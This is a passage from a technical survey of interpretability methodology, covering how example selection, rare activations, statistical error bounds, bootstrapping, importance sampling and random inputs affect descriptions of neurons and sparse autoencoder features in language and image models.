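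Even a modest top-and-random score may depend little on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and found that GPT-4's predictions had an average score of 0.160. A rule that predicted 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227. The rule has an unfair advantage because it is based on which excerpts are the top ones, but it doesn't use the description.

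Correlation is higher when predictions distinguish between excerpts and when they identify the right tokens within an excerpt. Let $\eta^2$ be the share of the variance in activation that lies between excerpts. If a prediction assigns each token the true average activation of its excerpt, its correlation with the actual activations is exactly $\eta$, even though it contains no information about which tokens matter within the excerpt. In Chen's sample, $\eta$ averaged 0.288. Reporting the correlation within excerpts separately would show whether a description also identifies the right tokens.

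OpenAI's release allows other choices. For each neuron, it includes top-activating excerpts, random samples from several quantiles and a completely random sample, according to the project's README, reposted on Ecosyste.ms.

### How selection changes the description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared three of these rules on more than 500 SAE features: taking the passages that activate the feature most strongly, drawing active passages at random, and sampling active passages from each quantile. A language model wrote each description from 40 passages chosen by one of these rules. The team then tested every description on 100 active passages, ten from each decile of the feature's activations, and 100 where the feature was inactive.

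Descriptions based on top examples scored slightly worse on two tests. Their median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.76 for random examples and 0.77 for quantiles, and the median detection scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74. Descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51. Random and quantile selection scored almost the same, as expected from the arithmetic above, because both give the same mix on average. Scores varied far more between features than between selection rules. With top examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83. On a third test, which used the similarity between numerical representations of the description and the passage, top examples did best, with 0.70 against 0.66 and 0.68.

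Descriptions based on top examples involved a tradeoff that these medians don't show. They were better at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the passages where it was weakly active. One feature's strongest activations suggested a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from its whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description based on the whole range scored 0.95 on fuzzing, while the one about buffers scored 0.80.

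For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse description. The feature's top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Given examples from the whole range, the language model missed the pattern and wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance.

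A researcher can't know in advance whether a new feature will behave like the buffer feature or the food feature, so it seems sensible to write one description from each kind of sample and keep the one that predicts better across the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not reveal the weakness of descriptions written from those same activations.

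### Features with too few examples

All of these rules need enough active passages to choose from. The comparison above used 140 per feature, 40 for writing the description and 100 for testing it. Paulo and colleagues looked for activations in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, and found that many features of an SAE for the model Gemma 2 9B hardly ever fired:

| SAE and corpus | Fired at most about 200 times | Never fired |
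|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features, RedPajama-v2 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features, the Pile | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features, RedPajama-v2 | about 10% | not reported |

Thirty percent of the larger SAE is about 39,000 features in each layer. Fewer features were missing on the Pile, probably because it was closer to the SAE's training data. The table's figures come from passages of 256 tokens. Longer passages also reduced the number of missing features. With 1,024 tokens, the length used in the SAE's training, the share of features that never fired on RedPajama-v2 fell from 15% to 5%.

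Among the features that fired, the median detection score was similar for the two corpora, at 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile. But these medians exclude features that fired too rarely to be scored. If rare features are also harder to describe, an average over the scored ones will make an SAE look more interpretable than it is.

### What top examples leave untested

Top-activating examples remain standard evidence. Gu, Beattie and colleagues call them common practice for interpreting SAE features in image models in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap choose language-model neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and a readout of what their outputs contribute. These neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers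 trained on labeled data usually did better still. Such evidence can therefore be good enough for finding a useful unit quickly.

The top passages are much weaker evidence that a description is right. Suppose the corpus for the invented unit contains 400 bread recipes. The unit fires strongly on 80 of them and is silent on the other 320. All of the top 20 passages fit the description "bread recipes", so it would get a perfect result in a test on those passages. But only 4% of the passages that activate the unit are bread recipes, and only 20% of the bread recipes activate the unit. The description is too narrow, because it leaves out kilns and other baking, and too broad, because it covers 320 recipes that don't activate the unit.

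Testing on weaker activations would reveal the kilns but not the 320 silent recipes, because every passage in such a test activates the unit. To find those, the researcher has to start from inputs that fit the description and check whether the unit fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that combines both checks by measuring whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the described concept. This test is hard to apply to a vague description, since people may disagree about which inputs fit it.

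Random silent passages are a poor substitute for inputs that fit the description. Only about 0.3% of the invented unit's silent passages are bread recipes, so a random set of 20 would include at least one about 6% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, makes the same criticism of random counterexamples and expects the problem to grow as SAEs get larger and their features more specific. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from passages that activate features with nearly the same decoder direction. Another option is to have a model write texts that fit the description.

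Gu and colleagues ran a demanding test of this sort on images. For each of 1,000 features, they found five pairs of images that the image model represented as similar but that differed sharply in the feature's activation, and asked GPT-5.6-Terra which image in each pair had the higher activation. They gave it either the feature's top examples alone or those examples plus images with low activations. Adding the low-activation images raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points in all eight combinations of dataset and image model. On one dataset of bird photographs, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0%, where chance is 50%. The contrast seems to help the evaluator work out which property of a top example matters.

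Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues say in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) that crowdsourced studies typically show raters only the highest-activating inputs, which makes the results unreliable. Importance sampling can make it affordable to test a wider range of inputs.

A test with many silent examples can still reveal the answers through its format. Fuzzing, for example, marks tokens in both silent and active passages. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features, and found an average of 3.6 marks in silent passages and 1.9 in active ones. When given the number of marks on the silent passages, a rule that only counted marks had 96.9% accuracy, averaged over active and silent passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

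A high score is therefore weak evidence for the description, although Chen found no sign that the two language models tested were counting marks. When Chen cut passages at random positions to remove the cues about where activations peaked, a scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. The descriptions did contain real information, and comparing them with shuffled descriptions is an easy way to check this.

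### Describing each range of activation

A unit like the invented one may need more than one description. The method in *Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a unit's activations into clusters by value and finds a separate description for each cluster. Each description is a logical formula built from labeled concepts, such as "bread or cake, and not shop".

These descriptions can be tested without choosing examples. *Beyond Top Activations* uses each description to predict activations numerically. If the concepts in a cluster's formula are present in an input, the predicted activation is the middle of that cluster's range. For the invented unit, the predictions would be 1 for kilns, 4 for other baking and 8 for bread recipes. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over a full test set of 10,000 inputs, so it also counts inputs that activate the unit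 weakly or not at all.

More descriptions are not always better, because a search for the best formula will return one even for a cluster of weak activations with nothing in common. Reporting how well each cluster's formula matches the neuron's activations on new inputs would show which formulas are worth keeping.

Dividing a unit's activations into ranges is informative only if different concepts produce different values. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure this with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between a unit's activation distributions for two concepts. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum if they do not overlap. Bread recipes and kilns would be at the maximum for the invented unit, so its activation alone would distinguish them. If both concepts produced values from 0 to 10 in the same proportions, no choice of ranges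 would separate them.

### Counting the concepts in a neuron

The number of concepts a researcher finds in a unit depends on the minimum activation an example needs to be included. Above 60% of its maximum activation, the invented unit responds only to bread recipes. The strongest quarter of its active passages covers two related concepts, with all 80 bread recipes and all 420 passages about other baking. The full set of active passages also includes passages about kilns and furnaces.

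Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In the same preliminary audits, about 7% had two related jobs and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says that the threshold for weak activations strongly affects these figures. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. In a closer look at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

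Cammarata doesn't apply one cutoff to every neuron, and is wary of both percentiles and fixed fractions of the maximum. One reason to avoid a single cutoff is that neurons differ in how often and how strongly they fire. But without a stated cutoff, another researcher could count the same neuron's concepts differently, with no way to settle the disagreement. The *Titanic* examples suggest that weak activations usually extend a neuron's main concept instead of adding an unrelated one. If so, a lower cutoff would change the number of related concepts more than the number of arbitrary mixtures, and Cammarata's argument depends on the number of arbitrary mixtures.

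Tigges and colleagues give a reason to concentrate on strong activations. In a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single group of related functions or one group that matters far more than the others. Their descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the comparison was with random text, the easier kind of test described above.

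The case for ignoring weak activations may not apply to every model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. Tigges and colleagues' model needed 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. The Gemma 3 models needed more, from 37.9% of their neurons in the smallest model down to 21.5% in the largest. A description based only on the strongest activations could therefore leave out more of what affects the output in the Gemma 3 models.

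Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% measures how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time. It doesn't depend on top-activating inputs sharing a theme, and it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles.

Their example of the neuron that adds the name John also shows how a selection rule can miss the activations that matter. The neuron, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds John when its activation is negative, and an existing automated description of when it activates does not mention the name. Sorting its recorded activations from highest to lowest would put the negative ones at the bottom of the list, and setting negative activations to zero, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 XL, would erase them.

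## Sample size, rare activations and reweighting

Even if a researcher samples at random from exactly the right distribution and uses every activation, the results will contain some error because the sample is finite. This error is small for common events. But most SAE features fire on well under 1% of tokens, and many concepts appear in only a few images per thousand, so a large dataset can still contain little information about any one of them.

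### Units that stay silent

If a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that it fires on none of $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, since $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. A researcher who sees no activations in $n$ inputs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the firing rate is below about $3/n$.

If a unit does not fire on any of 1,000 inputs, the limit is 0.3%, which is not very informative for SAE features. A feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens, the average for features that do not reappear on retraining, has about a one in six chance of not firing on any of 1,000 independent tokens. A million inputs without a firing lower the limit to 3 in a million, but the unit could still fire 3,000 times a day in a model that processes a billion tokens a day.

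Measuring how often a feature fires takes more data than detecting that it fires at all. If a feature fires rarely, at rate $p$, the standard error of the rate estimated from $n$ independent tokens is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ of the rate. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 activations, which means about 23,000 tokens for a feature that fires on 0.44% of them and 10 million for one that fires on 1 in 100,000.

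### Tokens from the same document

Tokens from one document are not independent. The document usually stays on one topic, and a language model's activations at each token also reflect the text before it. If a feature fires on one token, it is more likely to fire on the next.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how many consecutive tokens SAE features stay active in five language models. The runs generally got longer in deeper layers, but levelled off or shortened slightly in the last quarter of the network. Features that fire often have longer runs by chance, so the paper also measured runs after shuffling the token positions in each sequence, which keeps the firing rates but destroys the order. After shuffling, the growth with depth largely disappeared. The same text therefore probably contains fewer independent observations of a deep feature than of a shallow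 one.

Spacing the tokens out within a document may not solve the problem. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a feature fires, the model's later activations stay more aligned than usual with that feature's direction. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences that joined sentences from different documents, so some of the dependence comes from the document as a whole. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the correlations also change with position in the text, so early and late tokens come from different distributions.

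A standard correction divides the number of tokens by $1+(m-1)c$, where $m$ is the number of tokens per document and $c$ is the average correlation between a unit's activations on two tokens from the same document. With 1,000 documents of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The estimate of the unit's mean activation from these 100,000 tokens is then about as precise as one from 17,000 independent tokens.

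When a unit never fires in a sample, it is safer to base the upper limit on its firing rate on the number of documents than on the number of tokens. If a feature is silent on all 320,000 tokens that van der Ben and colleagues drew from a corpus, the limit would be about 1 in 107,000 if the tokens were independent. Counting only the 10,000 passages as independent gives 3 in 10,000. This weaker limit also holds for tokens, because the share of tokens on which a feature fires cannot exceed the share of equal-length passages in which it fires at least once. Extra tokens from a document take almost no extra computation, since the network computes their activations anyway, but new documents provide more information.

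### The largest activation grows with the dataset

Estimates of a neuron's firing rate and mean activation converge as the dataset grows, but the maximum keeps rising. The largest of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million is about 4.9 above it. The maximum grows faster for distributions with heavier tails. If activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average maximum is 7.5 for 1,000 draws and 14.4 for a million.

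A unit may reach a higher maximum on a larger dataset simply because the dataset is larger. Thresholds set as a fraction of the maximum also depend on dataset size. For Gaussian activations with mean 0, half the maximum is about 1.6 standard deviations with 1,000 inputs and 2.4 with a million. The share of inputs above the threshold therefore falls from 5.3% to 0.8%, although the unit is the same. To compare two datasets fairly, a researcher can draw equal-sized samples from both, or compare a fixed quantile, such as the level that 1% of activations exceed.

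The growth is regular enough to forecast. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test set to estimate how likely the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment are to produce a harmful behaviour. It scores each query by how readily it elicits the behaviour, fits a straight line relating the highest quantiles of the score to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line to the size of the deployment. This works if the tail falls off roughly exponentially. In the exponential example above, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds about 2.3 to the expected maximum. The same approach could forecast a unit's strongest activation in use, but a line fitted to web pages would not account for strong activations on kinds of input missing from the sample, such as tool calls.

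### Error bounds for a unit's label

To label a unit, researchers often score many candidate concepts against its activations and keep the best. Yan and colleagues derived limits on how far such a score, computed on $n$ inputs, can be from its true value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{(accuracy)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}\ \text{(AUROC)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2u}}\ \text{(IoU)}.$$

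Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit fires and the concept is present, or the unit is silent and the concept is absent. AUROC is another name for the AUC, and IoU is intersection over union. The symbol $\rho$ stands for the share of inputs that contain the concept, and $u$ for the number of inputs on which the unit fires, the concept is present, or both.

The table gives the bounds for 50,000 inputs at 95% confidence. The IoU column assumes that the unit fires on 250 inputs and that the smaller of the two sets (inputs that activate the unit and inputs that contain the concept) lies entirely within the larger.

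| Concept and number of candidates | Accuracy | AUROC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5% of inputs, one candidate | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| In 0.1% of inputs, one candidate | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| In 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 candidates | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The bounds are wider for rare concepts because a concept present in 0.1% of 50,000 inputs appears in only 50 of them. They are also wider when there are 1,000 candidates, because each candidate is another chance for a misleading score. Yan and colleagues replace $\delta$ with $\delta/1000$ so that the bounds hold for all the candidates at once.

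Choosing the best-scoring concept can double the error, since its score may be too high while the score of the truly best concept is too low. If all 1,000 concepts are this rare, the chosen concept's AUROC is only guaranteed to be within 0.65 of the best one's, which is useless because chance and perfect AUROC differ by only 0.5.

Accuracy has the tightest bound, but it is a poor measure for a unit that rarely fires. If a unit fires on 0.5% of inputs, a description that matches no input is 99.5% accurate.

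The bounds cover the worst case, and typical errors can be much smaller. For that empty description, the usual margin of error would be about 0.0006, a tenth of the bound. Yan and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets to measure typical errors. When 5% of inputs contained the concept, accuracy converged fastest, followed by AUROC. When only 0.1% did, AUROC and recall did much worse than IoU and precision. Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit fires, so it depends on very few inputs when the concept is rare. Precision is the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the concept, so it was calculated over the 5% of inputs on which the simulated unit fired.

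AUROC did much better on real photographs than in the simulations of rare concepts. Yan and colleagues tested the final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and used the class each neuron predicts as its concept. They suspect that AUROC converged quickly because these neurons separate their classes so well. Neurons in the middle of the network may not separate concepts as well.

Small samples can also change a neuron's label. CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image–text model to match neurons with words, gave one ResNet-50 neuron the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the number of photographs varied from 100 to 50,000. Another neuron's labels included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python".

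The bounds assume independent draws from the distribution of interest, so they do not apply to a different one. For example, testing on fifty thousand everyday photographs does not bound the error on medical scans.

### Resampling the probing dataset

A researcher can also use the *bootstrap* to test how much a label depends on the particular inputs in a dataset. This means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Yan and colleagues do this 100 times, label the neuron again on each new dataset and count how often they get each label. They then collect the labels, starting with the most frequent, until the collected labels account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

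This takes less time than it might seem, because the network has to process the original images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on one image model, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time.

The results varied greatly between models. In the table, "top label" is the average share of runs that gave a neuron its most frequent label, and "labels" is the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of a neuron's runs.

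| Image model | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, a neuron's most frequent Network Dissection label appeared in barely more than a quarter of the runs, so a single run would usually have given a label other than this one. Some of the other labels may be near-synonyms, which count as disagreements in these figures, so it would help to group similar labels before counting.

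Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that the collection includes the best concept, if that concept is among the candidates and beats all the others by a fixed margin. For 50,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates, each present in 5% of inputs, the bound is about 99% when the best concept leads by 0.1 in AUROC. If each concept is present in only 0.1% of inputs, the bound gives no guarantee.

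However, the proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they all reuse one original dataset. If that dataset happens to be unrepresentative, every run has the same problem. The bootstrap is therefore better evidence that a label is unstable than that it is correct.

The bootstrap doesn't help with a unit that never fires in the original dataset. The unit won't fire in any resample either, so the estimated rate is always exactly zero, with no apparent uncertainty. The right limit to report is $3/n$. With text, it also makes sense to resample whole documents, since resampling individual tokens would treat them as independent.

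### Importance sampling

If a researcher knows how the probing distribution $P$ differs from the distribution of interest $Q$, it may be possible to correct for the difference. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of an input under the two distributions, and let $h(x)$ be the quantity to average. For a firing rate, $h(x)$ is 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\sum_x q(x)h(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,h(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,h],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

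*Importance sampling* draws inputs from $P$ and multiplies each result by its weight $w$. For example, in the invented corpus of 80% web pages and 20% chat, politeness raised a unit's activation by 0.2 on average. If users send 10% web pages and 90% chat, each web page gets a weight of $0.1/0.8=0.125$ and each chat gets $0.9/0.2=4.5$. The weighted average effect is −0.85, the correct value for those users.

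The correction has a cost, because a few heavily weighted inputs now determine most of the result. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted inputs that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}.$$

In the example, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=0.8\times0.125^2+0.2\times4.5^2=4.06$, so 10,000 inputs are worth about 2,460.

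Researchers can also choose $P$ deliberately to reduce the error. The variance of an estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[w^2h^2]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h]^2\right),$$

and only its first term depends on $P$. Since the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w^2h^2]\ \ge\ \left(\mathbb{E}_P[w|h|]\right)^2=\left(\mathbb{E}_Q|h|\right)^2.$$

The two sides are equal when $w|h|$ is the same for every input drawn, which happens when $p(x)$ is proportional to $q(x)|h(x)|$. The best distribution to draw from therefore favours inputs that are common under $Q$ or contribute a lot to the average. For a firing rate, it contains only inputs that activate the unit. Constructing it exactly requires already knowing the answer, but an approximation can still save a lot of work.

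### Choosing images for human raters

*Beyond Top Activations* uses this idea to test descriptions of neurons in image models. The score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. The activations take little compute, but people have to judge whether each image contains the concept. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

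The best images to label are those where the activation and the concept's presence, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, have a large product. The activations are known in advance, but the concept's presence is not, so the team estimates it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. The team draws 80% of images according to this estimated product and 20% uniformly, then uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Because of the uniform share, every image keeps at least a fifth of its original chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 5, even if SigLIP fails to detect the concept at all.

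This method needed about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy, according to the version published at CVPR 2026. The first preprint, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported about 30 times fewer. The preprint also tested a variant without SigLIP, which selected images roughly in proportion to the square of the standardised activation. This variant did worse than the SigLIP version but much better than uniform sampling, so it is a reasonable choice when no model can recognise the concept.

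Human error is a second source of noise, and it is a bigger problem for rare concepts. Raters on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23% of the time. If a rater judged 1,000 images and only one contained the concept, the rater would wrongly answer "yes" for about 230 of the others. The team therefore combines three ratings using Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose the concept has a 5% prior chance of being present. Two "yes" ratings and one "no" would win a majority vote, but they raise the chance to only 15%. Three "yes" ratings raise it to 66%.

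Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron–description pairs by a factor of about 40, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The best method, Linear Explanations, produced descriptions whose average correlation with the neurons' activations was only about 0.2. It was the only method tested that fits the whole range of activations. Two newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrated on the strongest activations and produced descriptions that were too specific.

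### When reweighting fails

Weights can only change how much each input counts. If the data always have $x_2=x_1$, we can't learn what a unit does when $x_2=-x_1$ by reweighting them. Reweighting requires the data distribution to overlap with the target distribution, and in high dimensions even distributions that look similar may overlap very little.

Suppose a researcher has standard Gaussian noise and wants results for Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.5. For a single coordinate, the weight is

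$$w(x)=\sqrt{2}\,e^{-x^2/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=2\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{-x^2}\right]=\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\approx1.15.$$

In one dimension, 1,000 noise draws are worth about 866 draws from the target distribution. But the weights of independent coordinates multiply, so the factor is $1.15^{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With the unrounded base, it is about 4.2 in 10 dimensions and 1.8 million in 100. A million noise inputs with 100 coordinates would be worth less than one input from the target distribution. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, the factor is around $10^{49}$.

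Correcting in the opposite direction, from narrower draws to a wider target, is worse. If the draws have a variance of 0.5 and the target has a variance of 1, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is infinite even in one dimension. The draws rarely reach the target's tails, where the weights grow without limit.

The quantity $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1$ is the *chi-square divergence* between the two distributions. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that importance sampling is accurate for any bounded quantity, such as a firing rate, if the number of draws is much larger than $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. A less demanding measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\ln w$ over inputs from the target distribution. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in a fairly general setting, the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential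 of this divergence. In the 100-dimensional example, that is about 16,000 draws instead of 1.8 million.

*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two figures differ because rare, enormous weights dominate an average of squares but affect an average of logarithms much less. The KL figure is never higher than the chi-square figure, and it can be finite when the chi-square figure is infinite. But it also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and for the small image it is still about $10^{33}$.

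These increases in sample size apply when the quantity being estimated could depend on every coordinate. If a unit responds to only two coordinates, the researcher can compute weights from those two alone, and the required sample size grows by a factor of only $1.15^2$, or about 1.32. But the purpose of the study is often to find out which coordinates matter. With text, researchers can weight by just a few known categories, such as web pages and chat. This works if, within each category, the text in the corpus resembles what users send.

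The computed effective sample size can also be high when the overlap is poor. Suppose agent transcripts make up 1% of deployed inputs but only one in a million inputs in the corpus, while the remaining inputs are alike. Each transcript should get a weight of 10,000. But 99% of the time, a sample of 10,000 inputs will contain no transcripts. All its weights will then be equal, so the computed effective sample size will be 10,000, when the true figure is about 99. A feature that fires on every transcript and nothing else would appear never to fire, even though it fires on 1% of deployed inputs.

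Research on rare model outputs has run into a similar problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often small language models would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. Importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's activations, and both beat plain sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero. That zero does not justify the $3/n$ limit, because the inputs did not come from the distribution of interest.

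Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides a rare event into more common steps. It estimates the chance that the token's score passes a low threshold, then the chance that it passes a higher one given that it passed the first, and so on. It then multiplies these chances together. Nine steps, each with a one in ten chance, give a probability of one in a billion. The method works on the model's final-layer activations instead of text, and generates new activations from a distribution fitted to real ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a model with two. In principle, the same approach could estimate how often a unit exceeds a level that no recorded input reaches. The estimate would depend on how well the fitted distribution matches the extreme activations, where there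 are few real examples to check it against.

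## Random sampling of the input space

A dataset reveals little about how a neuron responds to inputs unlike those it contains, and reweighting the data can't fix this. Random sampling can in principle produce any input, but the researcher still has to choose which space to sample and how likely each part of it should be.

### What each method treats as the input space

For an image model, the simplest method is to draw every pixel value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The input space is then a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and every image in it is equally likely. Gaussian sampling has no such limits, so it can produce values that no real image contains. Image models usually receive pixel values with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. On the scale commonly used for ImageNet photographs, valid red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2. Gaussian noise with a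 mean of 0 puts about 3% of red values outside this range if its standard deviation is 1, and about 27% if it is 2.

The variance also affects how often a unit fires. The unit that fires when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2 does so on 7.9% of independent Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Halving the standard deviation lowers the rate to 0.2%, and doubling it raises the rate to 24%. As the standard deviation grows further, the rate approaches 50%, because the threshold becomes negligible compared with the inputs. A firing rate on noise therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the variance.

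A language model first turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*. Researchers can also replace these embeddings with random Gaussian vectors, but those can fall anywhere in a continuous space, while real tokens occupy only a finite set of points in it. GPT-2 small, for example, has 50,257 token embeddings in a 768-dimensional space.

Researchers can also skip the early layers and insert a random vector in the middle of the network, giving it the same mean and covariance as real activations to make it more realistic. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether such vectors behave like real activations. They took a real activation vector from an early layer of GPT-2 small, moved it in small steps towards a target, and measured how much the final layer's activations changed. The change was usually small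 at first and then suddenly large. The steepest change came after an average distance of 20.6 when the target was another real activation, and 26.2 when it was a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance. Real activations were also more robust to small disturbances than the Gaussian vectors were. The network therefore responds to some structure in real activations that the mean and covariance don't capture.

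### Random strings of tokens

Tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary are all real, but the resulting strings lack the word frequencies and word order of natural text. About one English word in 20 is "the". In uniform samples from GPT-2's vocabulary, a given token for "the" appears about once in 50,000 tokens, as often as any other token, including rare fragments of computer code.

*Frequency Matters* (2026) warns that small samples of natural text can miss the rare tokens and varied contexts that trigger a language model's most extreme activations. Sampling tokens uniformly can help because rare tokens then appear more often, but it doesn't supply those contexts.

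How well random strings work depends on what a unit responds to. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), 76% of the features of one SAE for GPT-2's eighth layer activate on at least one single token. Random strings have a reasonable chance of activating these features, although the surrounding gibberish could interfere. Features that need a phrase are much harder to activate. A particular pair of tokens has about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of appearing at a given position, so a sample of 262,144 random tokens has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. A minority of the features in that layer did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* describes the behaviour of these features as more semantically interesting, but they would probably look dead in a study that used random strings.

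### What Gaussian noise recovers

Gaussian noise has a mathematical property that makes it useful even when it looks nothing like real data. Suppose $f$ has a single input $x$, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0, variance $s^2$ and density $\varphi(x)$. The derivative of the density is $\varphi'(x)=-x\varphi(x)/s^2$, so $x\varphi(x)=-s^2\varphi'(x)$. Integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]=-s^2\!\int f(x)\varphi'(x)\,dx=s^2\!\int f'(x)\varphi(x)\,dx=s^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(x)],$$

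as long as $f$ has no jumps and does not grow too quickly. With many independent inputs, the same argument works for each one in turn, so

$$\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]=s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)].$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the vector of slopes of $f$ with respect to each input. This result, known as *Stein's lemma*, means that a researcher can estimate a unit's average gradient by feeding it noise, multiplying each noise input by the resulting activation and averaging the products.

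For a ReLU unit, which outputs $w\cdot x+b$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, the gradient is $w$ when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't. So

$$\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]=s^2\,\Pr(\text{unit fires})\;w.$$

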